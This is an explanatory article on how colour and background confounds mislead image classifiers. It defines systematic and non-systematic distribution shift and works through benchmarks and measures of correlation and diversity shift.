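# Measuring robustness to systematic and non-systematic shift in image classifiers with colour and background confounds

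## Background: how colour and background mislead an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "bus" or the digit 7. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of correctly labelled pictures. The training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match the labels, but the labels don't show which part of the picture they refer to. If most of the horses stand on grass, grass predicts the label "horse" almost as reliably as hooves and a mane do, and the classifier may come to depend on it. Such a classifier does well on new pictures of horses on grass but can fail on a horse in a car park.

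Researchers measure this dependence with benchmarks, which are standard sets of pictures for training and testing. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, built three in which each object usually appears with one colour or one kind of scene during training. Some test pictures give an object the colour or background that belonged to a different object in training, and others give it one that appeared nowhere in training. On one benchmark, an ordinary classifier got about 27% of pictures right with new colours and 1% with swapped ones, compared with 91% when the usual pairing held.

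### Training by average error

The ordinary way to train a classifier follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave it a general statement in 1991. Write *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, *w* for the adjustable numbers inside the network and *f(x, w)* for the network's answer. A loss function *L* measures how far the answer is from the correct label. The quantity one would like to make small is the true risk, the average loss over all the pictures the classifier could meet. Nobody can compute that, because nobody knows how those pictures are distributed. ERM puts the average loss over the *n* training pictures in its place:

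E(w) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁, w)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ, w))]

The training procedure takes a small batch of pictures, calculates which direction to change *w* in to lower their average loss, changes *w* slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The ERM formula does not distinguish a horse's legs from the grass under them, so a classifier can use any feature that lowers the average training error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) argued that minimising training error makes a model absorb every correlation in the training data, stable or not, and proposed an alternative to ERM.

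The justification for ERM rests on Vapnik's assumption that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Later images then share the statistics of the training images, including how often horses stand on grass, so a classifier that uses grass as evidence for a horse will make fewer mistakes. If the pairing of object and background changes, low training error is no longer a reason to expect low error on later images.

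### The red chairs

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about chairs. Suppose every chair in the training set is red. Redness is then a good way to recognise chairs, and a simpler one than looking for legs and backs. They say that preferring the simpler rule is arguably desirable, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Now suppose that only most of the chairs are red, but all of them have legs and backs. A person who noticed this would conclude that colour has little to do with being a chair.

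ERM does not necessarily teach a network to ignore colour. Suppose 80 in every 100 chairs in the training set are red and nothing else is. The rule "red means chair" never mislabels a training image as a chair, but it misses the other 20 chairs. The network can classify those by learning about legs and backs, or it can keep the colour rule and add something extra for the exceptions. Either way, the training error falls close to zero. The exceptions show that a chair need not be red, but the training set has no red object of another class, such as a table, to show that the rule can be wrong.

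A *confound* is a feature of the image, here colour or background, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. *Object features*, such as the shape of a digit or an animal, determine the correct label. Ahmed and colleagues call confounds "non-semantic" factors and object features "semantic" factors. A class's *biasing* colour or background is the one that appears in most of its training images. The training images that have it form the *majority group* (the red chairs in the example), and the rest form the *minority group*.

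This vocabulary rests on an assumption, which Ahmed and colleagues state openly, that object features will usually stay connected to the label when the data change and that simple background features often will not. The assumption is plausible for chairs and colours but less obvious for fish and water, because the background is a good guide to the label almost anywhere photos are likely to be taken.

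With the terms in place, four kinds of test set are easy to describe:

- An *in-distribution test* uses new images in which objects and confounds go together as they did in training.
- Under *systematic shift*, each object appears with the biasing colour or background of a different class, such as a 3 in the colour that most 7s had.
- Under *non-systematic shift*, each object appears with a colour or background absent from training.
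- A *held-out class* test shows a kind of object that training left out, on a familiar colour or background, to see whether the classifier's confidence drops.

### Why colour and background

Colour and background are the usual choice of confound partly because networks learn them easily. A network can recognise a red picture from little more than an average over pixels, whereas recognising a shape depends on how edges in different places fit together. Networks can prefer an easy feature even when a more difficult one is more reliable. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) showed this with networks trained on synthetic strings of zeros and ones, not pictures, in which two features indicated the label. The easy feature was a simple weighted sum of the input, while the difficult one depended on a combination of elements, none of which indicated the label alone. The models preferred the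 easy feature even when its reliability was only 0.8 and the difficult feature's was 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that a feature always indicates the label.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the two influences *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. One of the paper's standard examples is a network that relies on the background at the expense of the foreground object. The distinction also explains why the red chairs are harder for a network than for a person, since redness is more available to the network even though legs and backs are more predictive.

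Colour and background are also easy to manipulate. An experimenter can recolour a digit, or cut an animal out of one photograph and paste it into another, without changing the features that make the label correct. Pose would be harder to use this way, since turning an object changes its visible shape.

Colour and background can mislead networks outside artificial data too, because real photographs often pair objects with particular colours and backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) took photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object labels, erased the object and filled the hole with invented scenery. Six representative classifiers still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. They also pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds that ranged from typical of similar objects to typical of very different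 ones. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points across this range, and all 35 models tested showed a decline.

Current classifiers still use the object itself. When Bersch and colleagues put cut-out objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy dropped by only about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, so most of the evidence was coming from the object. The background matters most when it is typical of a different class. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used network trained on images with accompanying text, tends to classify pictures with railway tracks as "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the labelled object has nothing to do with trains. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) likewise treats links between objects and backgrounds as a continuing weakness of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2.

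### A case from 2018: animals in unfamiliar places

The example that papers in this field cite most readily is an older study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which used images from camera traps. Biologists fix these cameras in one spot, where they take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and no photographer chooses the scene.

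Beery and colleagues picked 20 locations in the American Southwest and sorted the animals into 15 classes. They trained a network on 13,553 images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the locations. They then tested it on odd-day images from the same ten locations and on images from nine locations not used in training. They used the remaining location for tuning. With empty frames removed, the network mislabelled 19.06% of images from the training locations and 41.04% from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so a change in species probably does not explain the difference.

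It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the background. The team repeated the experiment with each picture cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery. Errors fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. A crop keeps some vegetation around the animal, and a new location also brings different lighting, another camera and another viewing angle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that classifiers make more errors in new places, but weaker evidence that the background is the cause. Artificial test images are appealing because the background can change while everything else stays the same.

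The same paper is better known for its opening figure, which shows three photographs of cows with the tags that a commercial service, ClarifAI, produced for them. The cow on an alpine pasture got the tag "cow" with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was not among the top five tags for either of the two photographs by the sea. The figure was an illustration and involved no training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* turned it into a thought experiment about a network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". A year later, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) incorrectly reported that Beery's team had trained a network to tell camels from cows and found that it failed on beaches. The team's measured result came from the camera traps.

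*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a now-common arrangement in which one network finds the animal and a second names the species from the cropped image alone. Classifiers still have trouble in new places. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images, at 546 camera traps without adapting it to any of them. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Backgrounds may not fully explain these differences, since the traps also differ in which species the model has to tell apart.

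### Where the word "systematic" comes from

The term "systematic shift" goes back to a 1988 argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised an English phrase book might understand one sentence and not the other, but a native speaker would understand both. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They supposed that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and concluded that the mind could not, at the level of thought, be a neural network of the kind popular at the time. That conclusion remains controversial, but the idea of recombining known parts is still in use.

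Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether the neural networks of the day could do the same. They generated 20,910 simple commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk left", and paired each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then changed the training set so that "jump" appeared only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2% of the combined commands with "jump" right.

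The same experiment with "turn left" had quite a different result, with the best network reaching 90.3%. Lake and Baroni think this is because the action of turning left occurs inside many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in many combinations. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises a follow-up that tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again found that the networks did not learn to combine them properly.

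Ahmed and colleagues applied the word "systematic" to images in a narrower sense, as they acknowledge. They combine familiar whole objects with familiar colours or backgrounds in new pairings, such as a 3 in the colour of the 7s. They do not rearrange the parts of an object, so a good score under systematic shift does not show whether a classifier could recognise a familiar animal in an unfamiliar posture. A 3 in the colour of the 7s also carries a cue for a specific wrong answer, whereas the command "jump twice" was merely new to Lake and Baroni's networks.

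"Systematic" and "non-systematic" describe how the experimenter put the test images together. Under systematic shift, the test set rearranges colours or backgrounds that the training set already contained. Under non-systematic shift, the colour or background is itself new; the term does not mean that the shift is random or mild. Systematic shift is also different from systematic error in statistics, which leans the same way every time, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. The two are easy to confuse because a classifier that depends on colour will also err in a consistent direction under systematic shift, for example by calling a 3 a 7.

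## What counts as systematic and as non-systematic shift

When there are only a few colours, it is easy to tell a digit in another digit's colour from a digit in a new colour. Photographs of real scenes are harder to sort this way. Ahmed and colleagues define both shifts mathematically, so we can check which cases are clear under their definitions and which are ambiguous.

### The definitions in symbols

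An image *x* has two ingredients:

x = C(h_s, h_n)

Here h_s stands for the object features (s for "semantic"), h_n for the confound (n for "non-semantic"), and C for the process that combines them into a picture. For a coloured digit, h_s is the shape of the strokes, h_n is the colour, and C is the program that fills the strokes with the colour. The correct label *y* depends only on h_s.

In the training set, p(h_n | y) is the probability of each confound among images of class *y*, and p(h_n) is its probability among all images. For example, if 80% of the 3s are red, p(red | 3) = 0.8. The two probabilities are equal for every class if colour has nothing to do with the label, and the training set is biased when they differ.

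Three of the tests show ordinary examples of each class, with object features from p(h_s | y). Only the source of the confound changes:

- For an *in-distribution test*, the experimenter draws h_n from p(h_n | y), the class's own mix.
- For *systematic shift*, the experimenter picks a different class y′ at random and draws h_n from p(h_n | y′).
- For *non-systematic shift*, h_n comes from outside the support of p(h_n). The support is the set of values with a probability above zero, so these are colours or backgrounds that no training image of any class had.

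A held-out class test does the opposite by pairing a new object with a familiar confound. The score is the average accuracy, E[1{ŷ(x) = y}], where ŷ(x) is the classifier's answer for image x and y is the right answer. 1{…} equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E averages over the test images.

The formula for systematic shift is slightly looser than Ahmed and colleagues' test. In their coloured digits, 20% of each class's training images have one of ten extra colours that all the classes share. p(h_n | y′) includes those colours too, so the formula would put them on about a fifth of the test images. The actual test set gives each digit only the biasing colours of the other nine classes. "Systematic shift" normally refers to this stricter version.

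### Systematic shift and random reassignment

Many benchmarks change the pairings in a milder way, by choosing each test image's confound without regard to its class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They used nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and fish. Their Mixed-Rand test is random reassignment, because each background comes from a randomly chosen class, which is sometimes the object's own. Their Mixed-Next test is a form of systematic shift, because the background always comes from the next class in a fixed order.

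The type of shift changes the score of a classifier that relies on colour. Suppose nine classes are equally common and each has its own biasing colour in training. A classifier that looks only at colour, and answers with the class that colour belonged to in training, scores 0% under systematic shift because the colour always belongs to a different class. Under random reassignment, it scores 1/9, or 11.1%, because the digit gets its own colour back one time in nine. A classifier that ignores colour and recognises shapes with accuracy *a* scores *a* in every condition, as long as all the colours leave the shape equally visible.

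| Test | Colour of each test image | Colour-only classifier | Shape-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, confound strength 80% | own biasing colour in 80%, shared extra colours in 20% | 82.2% | *a* |
| Random reassignment | any of the nine biasing colours | 11.1% | *a* |
| Systematic shift | biasing colour of another class | 0% | *a* |
| Non-systematic shift | new colour, chosen without regard to class | 11.1% | *a* |

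The 82.2% is 80% plus a ninth of the remaining 20%. The 11.1% for new colours holds however the classifier maps them to classes, because if colour and class are unrelated, an answer based on colour alone is right one time in nine on average.

Random reassignment mixes two kinds of image. With nine classes, a ninth of the images keep a confound from their own class and the rest get one from another class, so

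A(random) = 1/9 × A(own) + 8/9 × A(other)

where A is the accuracy on each kind. The drop from A(own) to A(random) is therefore only eight ninths of the drop that a complete swap would cause. Xiao and colleagues measured the drop by comparing Mixed-Rand with a control in which each object sits on another background from its own class. It was 6 to 14 percentage points for classifiers trained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes alone. By the formula, a 22-point drop would be about 25 points if no object kept its own kind of background. That is a small correction, but with two classes random reassignment leaves half the images unchanged, and the measured drop is only half as large as the full one.

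The names used in the literature make this hard to spot. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines a "spurious correlation" test in which every combination of shape and colour is equally common at test time. This is random reassignment. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) adopts the same definition, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still compares images with a matching background against Mixed-Rand. A classifier that uses only colour would score 1/K on such tests, where K is the number of classes, and zero under systematic shift.

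New confounds also have several names. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses "attribute generalization" for attributes that are missing from training but present at test time. Wiles and colleagues call this "unseen data shift", but their test set also contains familiar values. If the colours are red, green and blue and only red is missing from training, two thirds of their test images have a familiar colour. This makes the score a weaker measure of performance on new colours than the score from a purely non-systematic test. Other papers distinguish correlation shift from diversity shift and provide numerical measures of both.

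### Borderline cases

A new shade can lie very close to a biasing colour. The coloured digits have 19 training colours, and the red of the 3s has the RGB code (255, 0, 0). The code (254, 0, 0) never occurs in training, so the formula counts a digit in that colour as non-systematic shift, although it looks the same. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by keeping every new test colour at least 50 units from all the others, measured as the straight-line distance between codes.

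The rule excludes near-copies of the biasing colours but still allows strong resemblances. A dark red of (200, 0, 0) is 55 units from the red of the 3s. The biasing blues of the 6s and the 8s are 127 units apart, so a blue halfway between them is about 64 units from each. Both shades would count as new unless they were close to one of the extra colours. A network that has learned to classify blue digits as 8s may well do the same with digits in the halfway blue. A 5 in that colour would be non-systematic by definition but would mislead the network much as systematic shift does.

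Backgrounds raise the same problem but have no colour code to measure it by. In the photographic benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues built, aeroplanes usually appear over canyons and trains in broadleaf forest. Waterfalls are among the new test scenes, so by name the shift is non-systematic, but a photograph of a waterfall may also show rock walls or a good deal of forest. The classification also depends on what counts as one value of h_n. A new photograph of a canyon has a familiar value if a value is a type of scene, but a new value if each photograph counts separately. Counting each photograph separately would make almost any realistic test non-systematic.

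Measuring resemblance helps only partly, because there is no neutral scale for deciding when a new background is close enough to a familiar one to count as familiar. Bersch and colleagues compared the weights that each of ten trained classifiers uses to recognise its classes, and counted classes with similar weights as close. When classifiers had to name an erased object from its background, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes, out of 1,000, closest to the correct one, so a background can suggest a group of related classes as well as one in particular. Accuracy on pasted objects declined steadily with this measure of distance, but followed different curves when the team took distances from language or from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings.

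The way the experimenter swaps backgrounds can also affect the score. Under the formula, each image gets a fresh random draw, so a dog may appear on the background of any of the eight other classes. Mixed-Next instead uses a fixed permutation, in which all objects of one class get backgrounds from the same other class. Both methods meet the definition of systematic shift, and a classifier that uses only the background scores 0% under either. But if a classifier uses both object and background, its score under a fixed permutation depends on which classes the experimenter paired. Xiao and colleagues found that some backgrounds mislead classifiers far more than others. The worst insect background made a classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, while most had a much smaller effect. A fresh draw is safer because it averages over more pairings.

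A random permutation may not count as systematic shift. Randomly shuffling nine backgrounds among nine classes leaves at least one class with its original background about 63% of the time, so the experimenter has to make sure that no class keeps its own.

Test images can also reuse the colours of the minority group. Suppose a test shows a 3 in one of the ten extra colours. This image belongs with the in-distribution tests, because all the digits shared those colours in training. The shift is not non-systematic, since the colour appeared in training, and it is not systematic under the stricter definition, since the colour was not any class's biasing colour. If the extra colour had appeared on 5s and 8s but never on 3s, the pairing would be new but the colour would not be associated with a single wrong class, so none of the definitions would fit well. If the minority group instead consists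 of digits in other digits' biasing colours, a test with swapped colours still meets the definition of systematic shift, even though the network has already been trained on those pairings.

The definitions fail altogether when the background is part of what the label means. ImageNet has a class called "coral reef", and a coral reef moved to a car park would no longer fit the label, so there is no h_n to swap. The definitions do work for "waterbird" if the label refers to the bird's species. A duck in a forest is still a waterbird, so a test that puts it there is legitimate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats water as a spurious cue for this reason, even though waterbirds spend their time on water. If the task were to label habitats, the same water would have to be treated as an object feature.

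### Can object and confound be separated?

In writing x = C(h_s, h_n), we assume that an experimenter can change one ingredient without changing the other. This is true by construction for coloured digits, even though the colour lies on the digit. It is less true for pasted photographs. Xiao and colleagues note that cut-out objects can have rough edges and traces of their old background, so they compare Mixed-Rand with pasted images rather than with untouched photographs. The object also leaves traces in the background. A classifier trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on images with the object removed, twice the rate of random guessing, probably because the size of the gap gave a clue to the class.

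In real photographs, object and surroundings affect each other. A cow on a beach may be lying down instead of grazing, in stronger light and with sand on its legs. Wiles and colleagues explicitly make the necessary assumption that training and test sets may combine attributes in different proportions, but the process that turns a given combination into a picture stays the same. Pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds satisfies this fairly well because the same cow appears on every background, but the test then leaves out the ways a real change of place would alter how the cow looks.

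A network may also mix information about an object and its background, even when the two are separate in the picture. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) studied image search, in which a network turns each object into a list of numbers and a program finds the closest match among about 845,000 others. They took the numbers only from the object's region and replaced everything outside it with grey. Ten networks kept between 28% and 67% of the accuracy they had with the full picture. On average, they kept 80% for the largest third of objects and 20% for the smallest third. With the background greyed out, a bench matched an aeroplane and a frisbee matched a cake.

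Some of this loss may reflect the mismatch between grey surroundings and a database of ordinary photographs. The finding suggests that the shape-only classifier in the table is an ideal that real networks approach to different degrees, and that removing the background is not a reliable way to bring them closer to it. It doesn't undermine the definitions, which concern pictures rather than networks.

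### Do object features persist?

Even when object features are cleanly separated from the others, someone has to decide that they should take priority. As with the red chairs, the training set of coloured digits has no red 7 to show how one should be labelled. Shape is the more reliable guide in training, but preferring it on a red 7 also requires assuming, as Ahmed and colleagues do, that the features people would accept as reasons for a label are more likely to remain predictive.

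This joins two ideas, and one can apply without the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. A paper could give several reasons. The most common, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. In 36%, the reason was that it was irrelevant to the task, and in 18%, that a person would not use it. Only 4% relied on causation, the textbook criterion.

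Bell and Wang give tidal range and the brightness of the night as an example of a lasting correlation that is not causal. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so a forecaster could predict tides quite well from moonlight, even though brightening the night would not move the sea. The correlation between fish and water is similar. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds under every possible change, so calling one "persistent" requires specifying which changes it persists under. In a synthetic benchmark, the experimenter specifies them by deciding to swap backgrounds and keep shapes. Outside the benchmark, the assumption of Ahmed and colleagues is likely to hold for a colour that came from the way someone collected the data, but unlikely to hold for a habitat.

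### Is the background legitimate evidence?

If some backgrounds are reliable, a classifier that uses them may be working correctly. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to the habit of dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious". They cite an earlier experiment in which one classifier learned from ImageNet objects and another from the backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. Xiao and colleagues estimated that their ordinary classifiers needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. According to the review in *Context in object detection* (2025), people also use context, particularly when something hides part of the object.

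The objection is right about unclear objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all camel photographs show sand but only one cow photograph in 200 does, and that cows and camels are equally common. Sand then favours "camel" by 100 to 1. If the animal is a blur whose shape favours "cow" by 5 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for "camel", and a sensible observer should follow the background. If the picture is sharp and the shape favours "cow" by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds are 100 to 1 for "cow", sand or no sand. (Multiplying the odds like this assumes that shape and background are independent within each class.)

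Systematic shift is informative because it tests what a classifier does when the background suggests the wrong class. If the object is easy to recognise, a wrong answer means that the classifier gave the background too much weight. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of their objects, some background could make a classifier name the background's class instead. They searched for the worst background, so this is not a typical error rate, but people can recognise most of the objects. A wrong answer is weaker evidence of a fault when the object is small or blurred, because following the background may then be the best guess available. A benchmark with many such objects will penalise sensible guesses as well as excessive reliance on the background.

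Another way to separate use from overuse is to show the classifier the context without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a search for real photographs that contain the suspicious feature but not the class it goes with. Madras and Zemel, in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, include similar pictures as "hard negatives", such as a large dining table with plates but no bowl. A classifier that uses the table as a hint can still correctly report no bowl, but one that depends on the table will report a bowl, which is wrong even if the table is useful context in other pictures.

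Ignoring the background can also reduce accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on Mixed-Rand pictures, its accuracy on Mixed-Next rose by 22.3 points compared with ordinary training, but it did worse on untouched photographs. Janouskova and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by classifying each picture twice, once from a crop around the object and once from the whole scene. Their program adjusts the confidence scores for how clearly the crop contains an object, then keeps the answer with the higher score. Across a wide range of ordinary and unusual backgrounds, the combination came close to the better of the two methods and often beat it.

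## Measuring the two shifts separately and together

A test set of photographs may show familiar backgrounds behind different objects than in training, and also include new backgrounds. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) propose two numbers for how any two labelled image datasets differ. *Correlation shift* covers features that appear in both datasets but go with different labels in each, and *diversity shift* covers features that appear in only one.

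### The two formulas

Let p be the distribution of the training images and q that of the test images. Ye and colleagues assume that some features determine the label in the same way in both datasets, and they leave those out of the measurement. Write z for a value of the remaining features, such as a colour. The set S holds the values that occur in only one dataset, so that p(z) × q(z) = 0, and the set T holds the values that occur in both. The scores are:

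D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

The integral adds up the contributions of all the values in a set. For a short list of colours it is an ordinary sum.

For each value z in the formula for diversity shift, either p(z) or q(z) is zero, so the difference between them is how common the value is in the dataset that has it. Halving the total keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the datasets have no values in common.

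In the formula for correlation shift, p(y | z) is the share of class *y* among the training images with value z, for example the share of 3s among the red digits. The sum over classes is 0 when a colour appears with the same mix of labels in both datasets, and 2 when it shares no labels between them. The square root is a weight that is small if the colour is rare in either dataset. Ye and colleagues say that other formulas are possible, and that the ones they chose give sensible and numerically stable results. They also assume that each class is equally common in training and test, and reweight the images where it is not.

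The two scores cannot add up to more than 1, so when diversity shift is high, correlation shift must be low. The square root of p(z) × q(z) is never larger than the average of p(z) and q(z), so correlation shift is at most the proportion of images whose value is in T, averaged over the two datasets. Diversity shift is the same average for S.

### Working the formulas for nine coloured digits

The nine-class Coloured MNIST of Ahmed and colleagues is simple enough to score by hand. If the classes are equally common, and 80% of the images in each class have its biasing colour while the rest have one of ten minority colours shared by all classes, then each biasing colour covers 0.8/9 of the training images and the minority colours together cover 0.2.

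Under systematic shift, the test set contains only the nine biasing colours, each on a ninth of the images. The minority colours are absent, so they make up S, and the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1.

The biasing colours make up T. Take the red of the 3s. Every red digit in training is a 3, so p(3 | red) = 1. In the test set no red digit is a 3, and each of the other eight digits accounts for an eighth of the red images. The sum over classes is |1 − 0| + 8 × |0 − 1/8| = 2. The other biasing colours give the same result, so

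D_cor = ½ × 9 × √(0.8/9 × 1/9) × 2 = √0.8 ≈ 0.89

Under non-systematic shift, the training and test sets have no colours in common, so T is empty and the correlation shift is 0. S contains every colour from either set, so the diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1.

The same arithmetic gives scores for other tests on these digits:

| Test set | Correlation shift | Diversity shift |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0 | 0 |
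| Majority group only (own biasing colour on every digit) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Random reassignment of the nine biasing colours | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Systematic shift | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| Non-systematic shift | 0 | 1 |

### Where the two vocabularies match

Non-systematic shift matches diversity shift well in this example, and systematic shift is almost entirely correlation shift. But each of Ye and colleagues' terms also covers cases that its counterpart does not.

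Diversity shift treats the two datasets alike, so a colour that disappears counts as much as a new one. This is why systematic shift scores 0.1 even though no test image has an unfamiliar colour. A test of the majority group alone also scores 0.1, although it is easier than the in-distribution test for a classifier that relies on colour. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on tabular data, reserves the term "diversity shift" for test data from a region that was missing in training, which is closer to non-systematic shift.

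Correlation shift covers any change in the link between a familiar feature and the label. It includes random reassignment, which scores eight ninths as high as systematic shift, and even a test in which colour predicts the label better than it did in training. A reader who knows only that a benchmark has "high correlation shift" cannot tell whether a colour-only classifier would score 0% or 11% on it.

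A training set can be biased even when the correlation shift is zero. The training digits are equally biased whether the test colours are swapped or new, but with new colours the correlation shift is 0 because the biasing colours do not appear in the test set. For the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, Ye and colleagues estimate a diversity shift of 0.92 and a correlation shift of 0.00. A network could still have learned to associate a species with the rocks at one training location, but the correlation shift would not reflect this because those rocks are absent from the test images.

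*NICO++*, for example, proposes a different pair of measures, one for covariate shift (a change in what the images look like) and one for concept shift (a change in how images relate to labels).

### Estimating the scores from photographs

Nobody can list every value of z in a collection of photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimate the scores in three steps.

1. They train a network to guess which dataset an image came from. The first part of the network reduces the image to eight numbers, and the second part combines these with the correct label to make the guess. The label is necessary because, under systematic shift, a red digit could come from either dataset, and only the combination of red and 3 reveals that it is a training image.
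2. They estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of these eight numbers. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every image and adds the curves up. They repeat it for each class separately.
3. They sample 10,000 points from this space and split them by overlap. A point counts towards diversity shift if the density of either dataset there is practically zero (below 10⁻¹²), and towards correlation shift if both densities are above 0.0005. Points in between count towards neither.

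The eight numbers may also carry information about the object itself. Ye and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because object features occur in both datasets with the same labels, so they should add almost nothing to either score.

To check the method, they used Colored MNIST, an older benchmark with two classes of digits and two colours, red and green. They set the link between colour and class to 0.1 in training and varied it from 0.9 down to 0.1 in the test set. The estimated correlation shift fell steadily from 0.67 to 0.00. The estimated diversity shift stayed at 0.00 until they turned the test digits blue, when it rose to 0.93. If the link is the share of one class that is red, the exact formula gives 0.8 rather than 0.67, so the estimates were somewhat low but moved in the right direction.

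The published estimates look less accurate on photographs. One dataset, a version of NICO, contains animals and vehicles on snow, in forests, on beaches and on grass. Ye and colleagues publish the number of images in each combination, which is enough to calculate the correlation shift by hand. Animals make up 30 of the 820 training images on snow but 90 of the 100 test images on snow, and the other three settings are similarly lopsided. Treating the setting as z gives a correlation shift of about 0.86, whereas the published estimate is 0.24. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the confound, the counts give 0.44 and the estimate is 0.29. NICO's shift is therefore larger than CelebA's by the counts but smaller by the estimates. The network trained to distinguish training from test images probably detected only part of the difference in settings.

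The estimates also depend on that network. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between architectures, but when they trained EfficientNet-b0 on Colored MNIST, five estimates of correlation shift ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs (passes through the data) and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the estimated diversity shift is 1.07 with an error of 0.80, even though the true value cannot exceed 1. The scores are precise enough to show which kind of shift dominates a dataset, but not to make small differences between datasets meaningful.

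### Sixteen algorithms on seven datasets

Ye and colleagues used the scores to sort seven datasets into two groups, then compared ERM with 15 algorithms designed to handle changes in the data. Many of these algorithms need training images from several *environments*, such as different hospitals. For example, VREx penalises differences in average loss between environments, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the environment with the highest loss. For each algorithm and dataset, Ye and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of settings and kept the best. They ran this search three times to get an average and an error bar.

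| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM accuracy | Best of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| OfficeHome | photos, art, clip art, product images | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3% | 63.8% |
| Terra Incognita | camera-trap location | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6% | 43.6% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7% | 95.5% |
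| Colored MNIST | link between digit and colour | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9% | 60.2% |
| CelebA | link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| NICO | link between object and setting | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1% | 74.3% |

An algorithm scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if below, and 0 otherwise. No algorithm had a positive total in both the diversity and correlation groups. RSC and MMD, the best in the diversity group with +2 each, fell to −1 in the correlation group. VREx and GroupDRO rose from −1 in the diversity group to +1 in the correlation group. Ye and colleagues conclude that an algorithm needs testing on both kinds of shift, because success on one may not carry over to the other.

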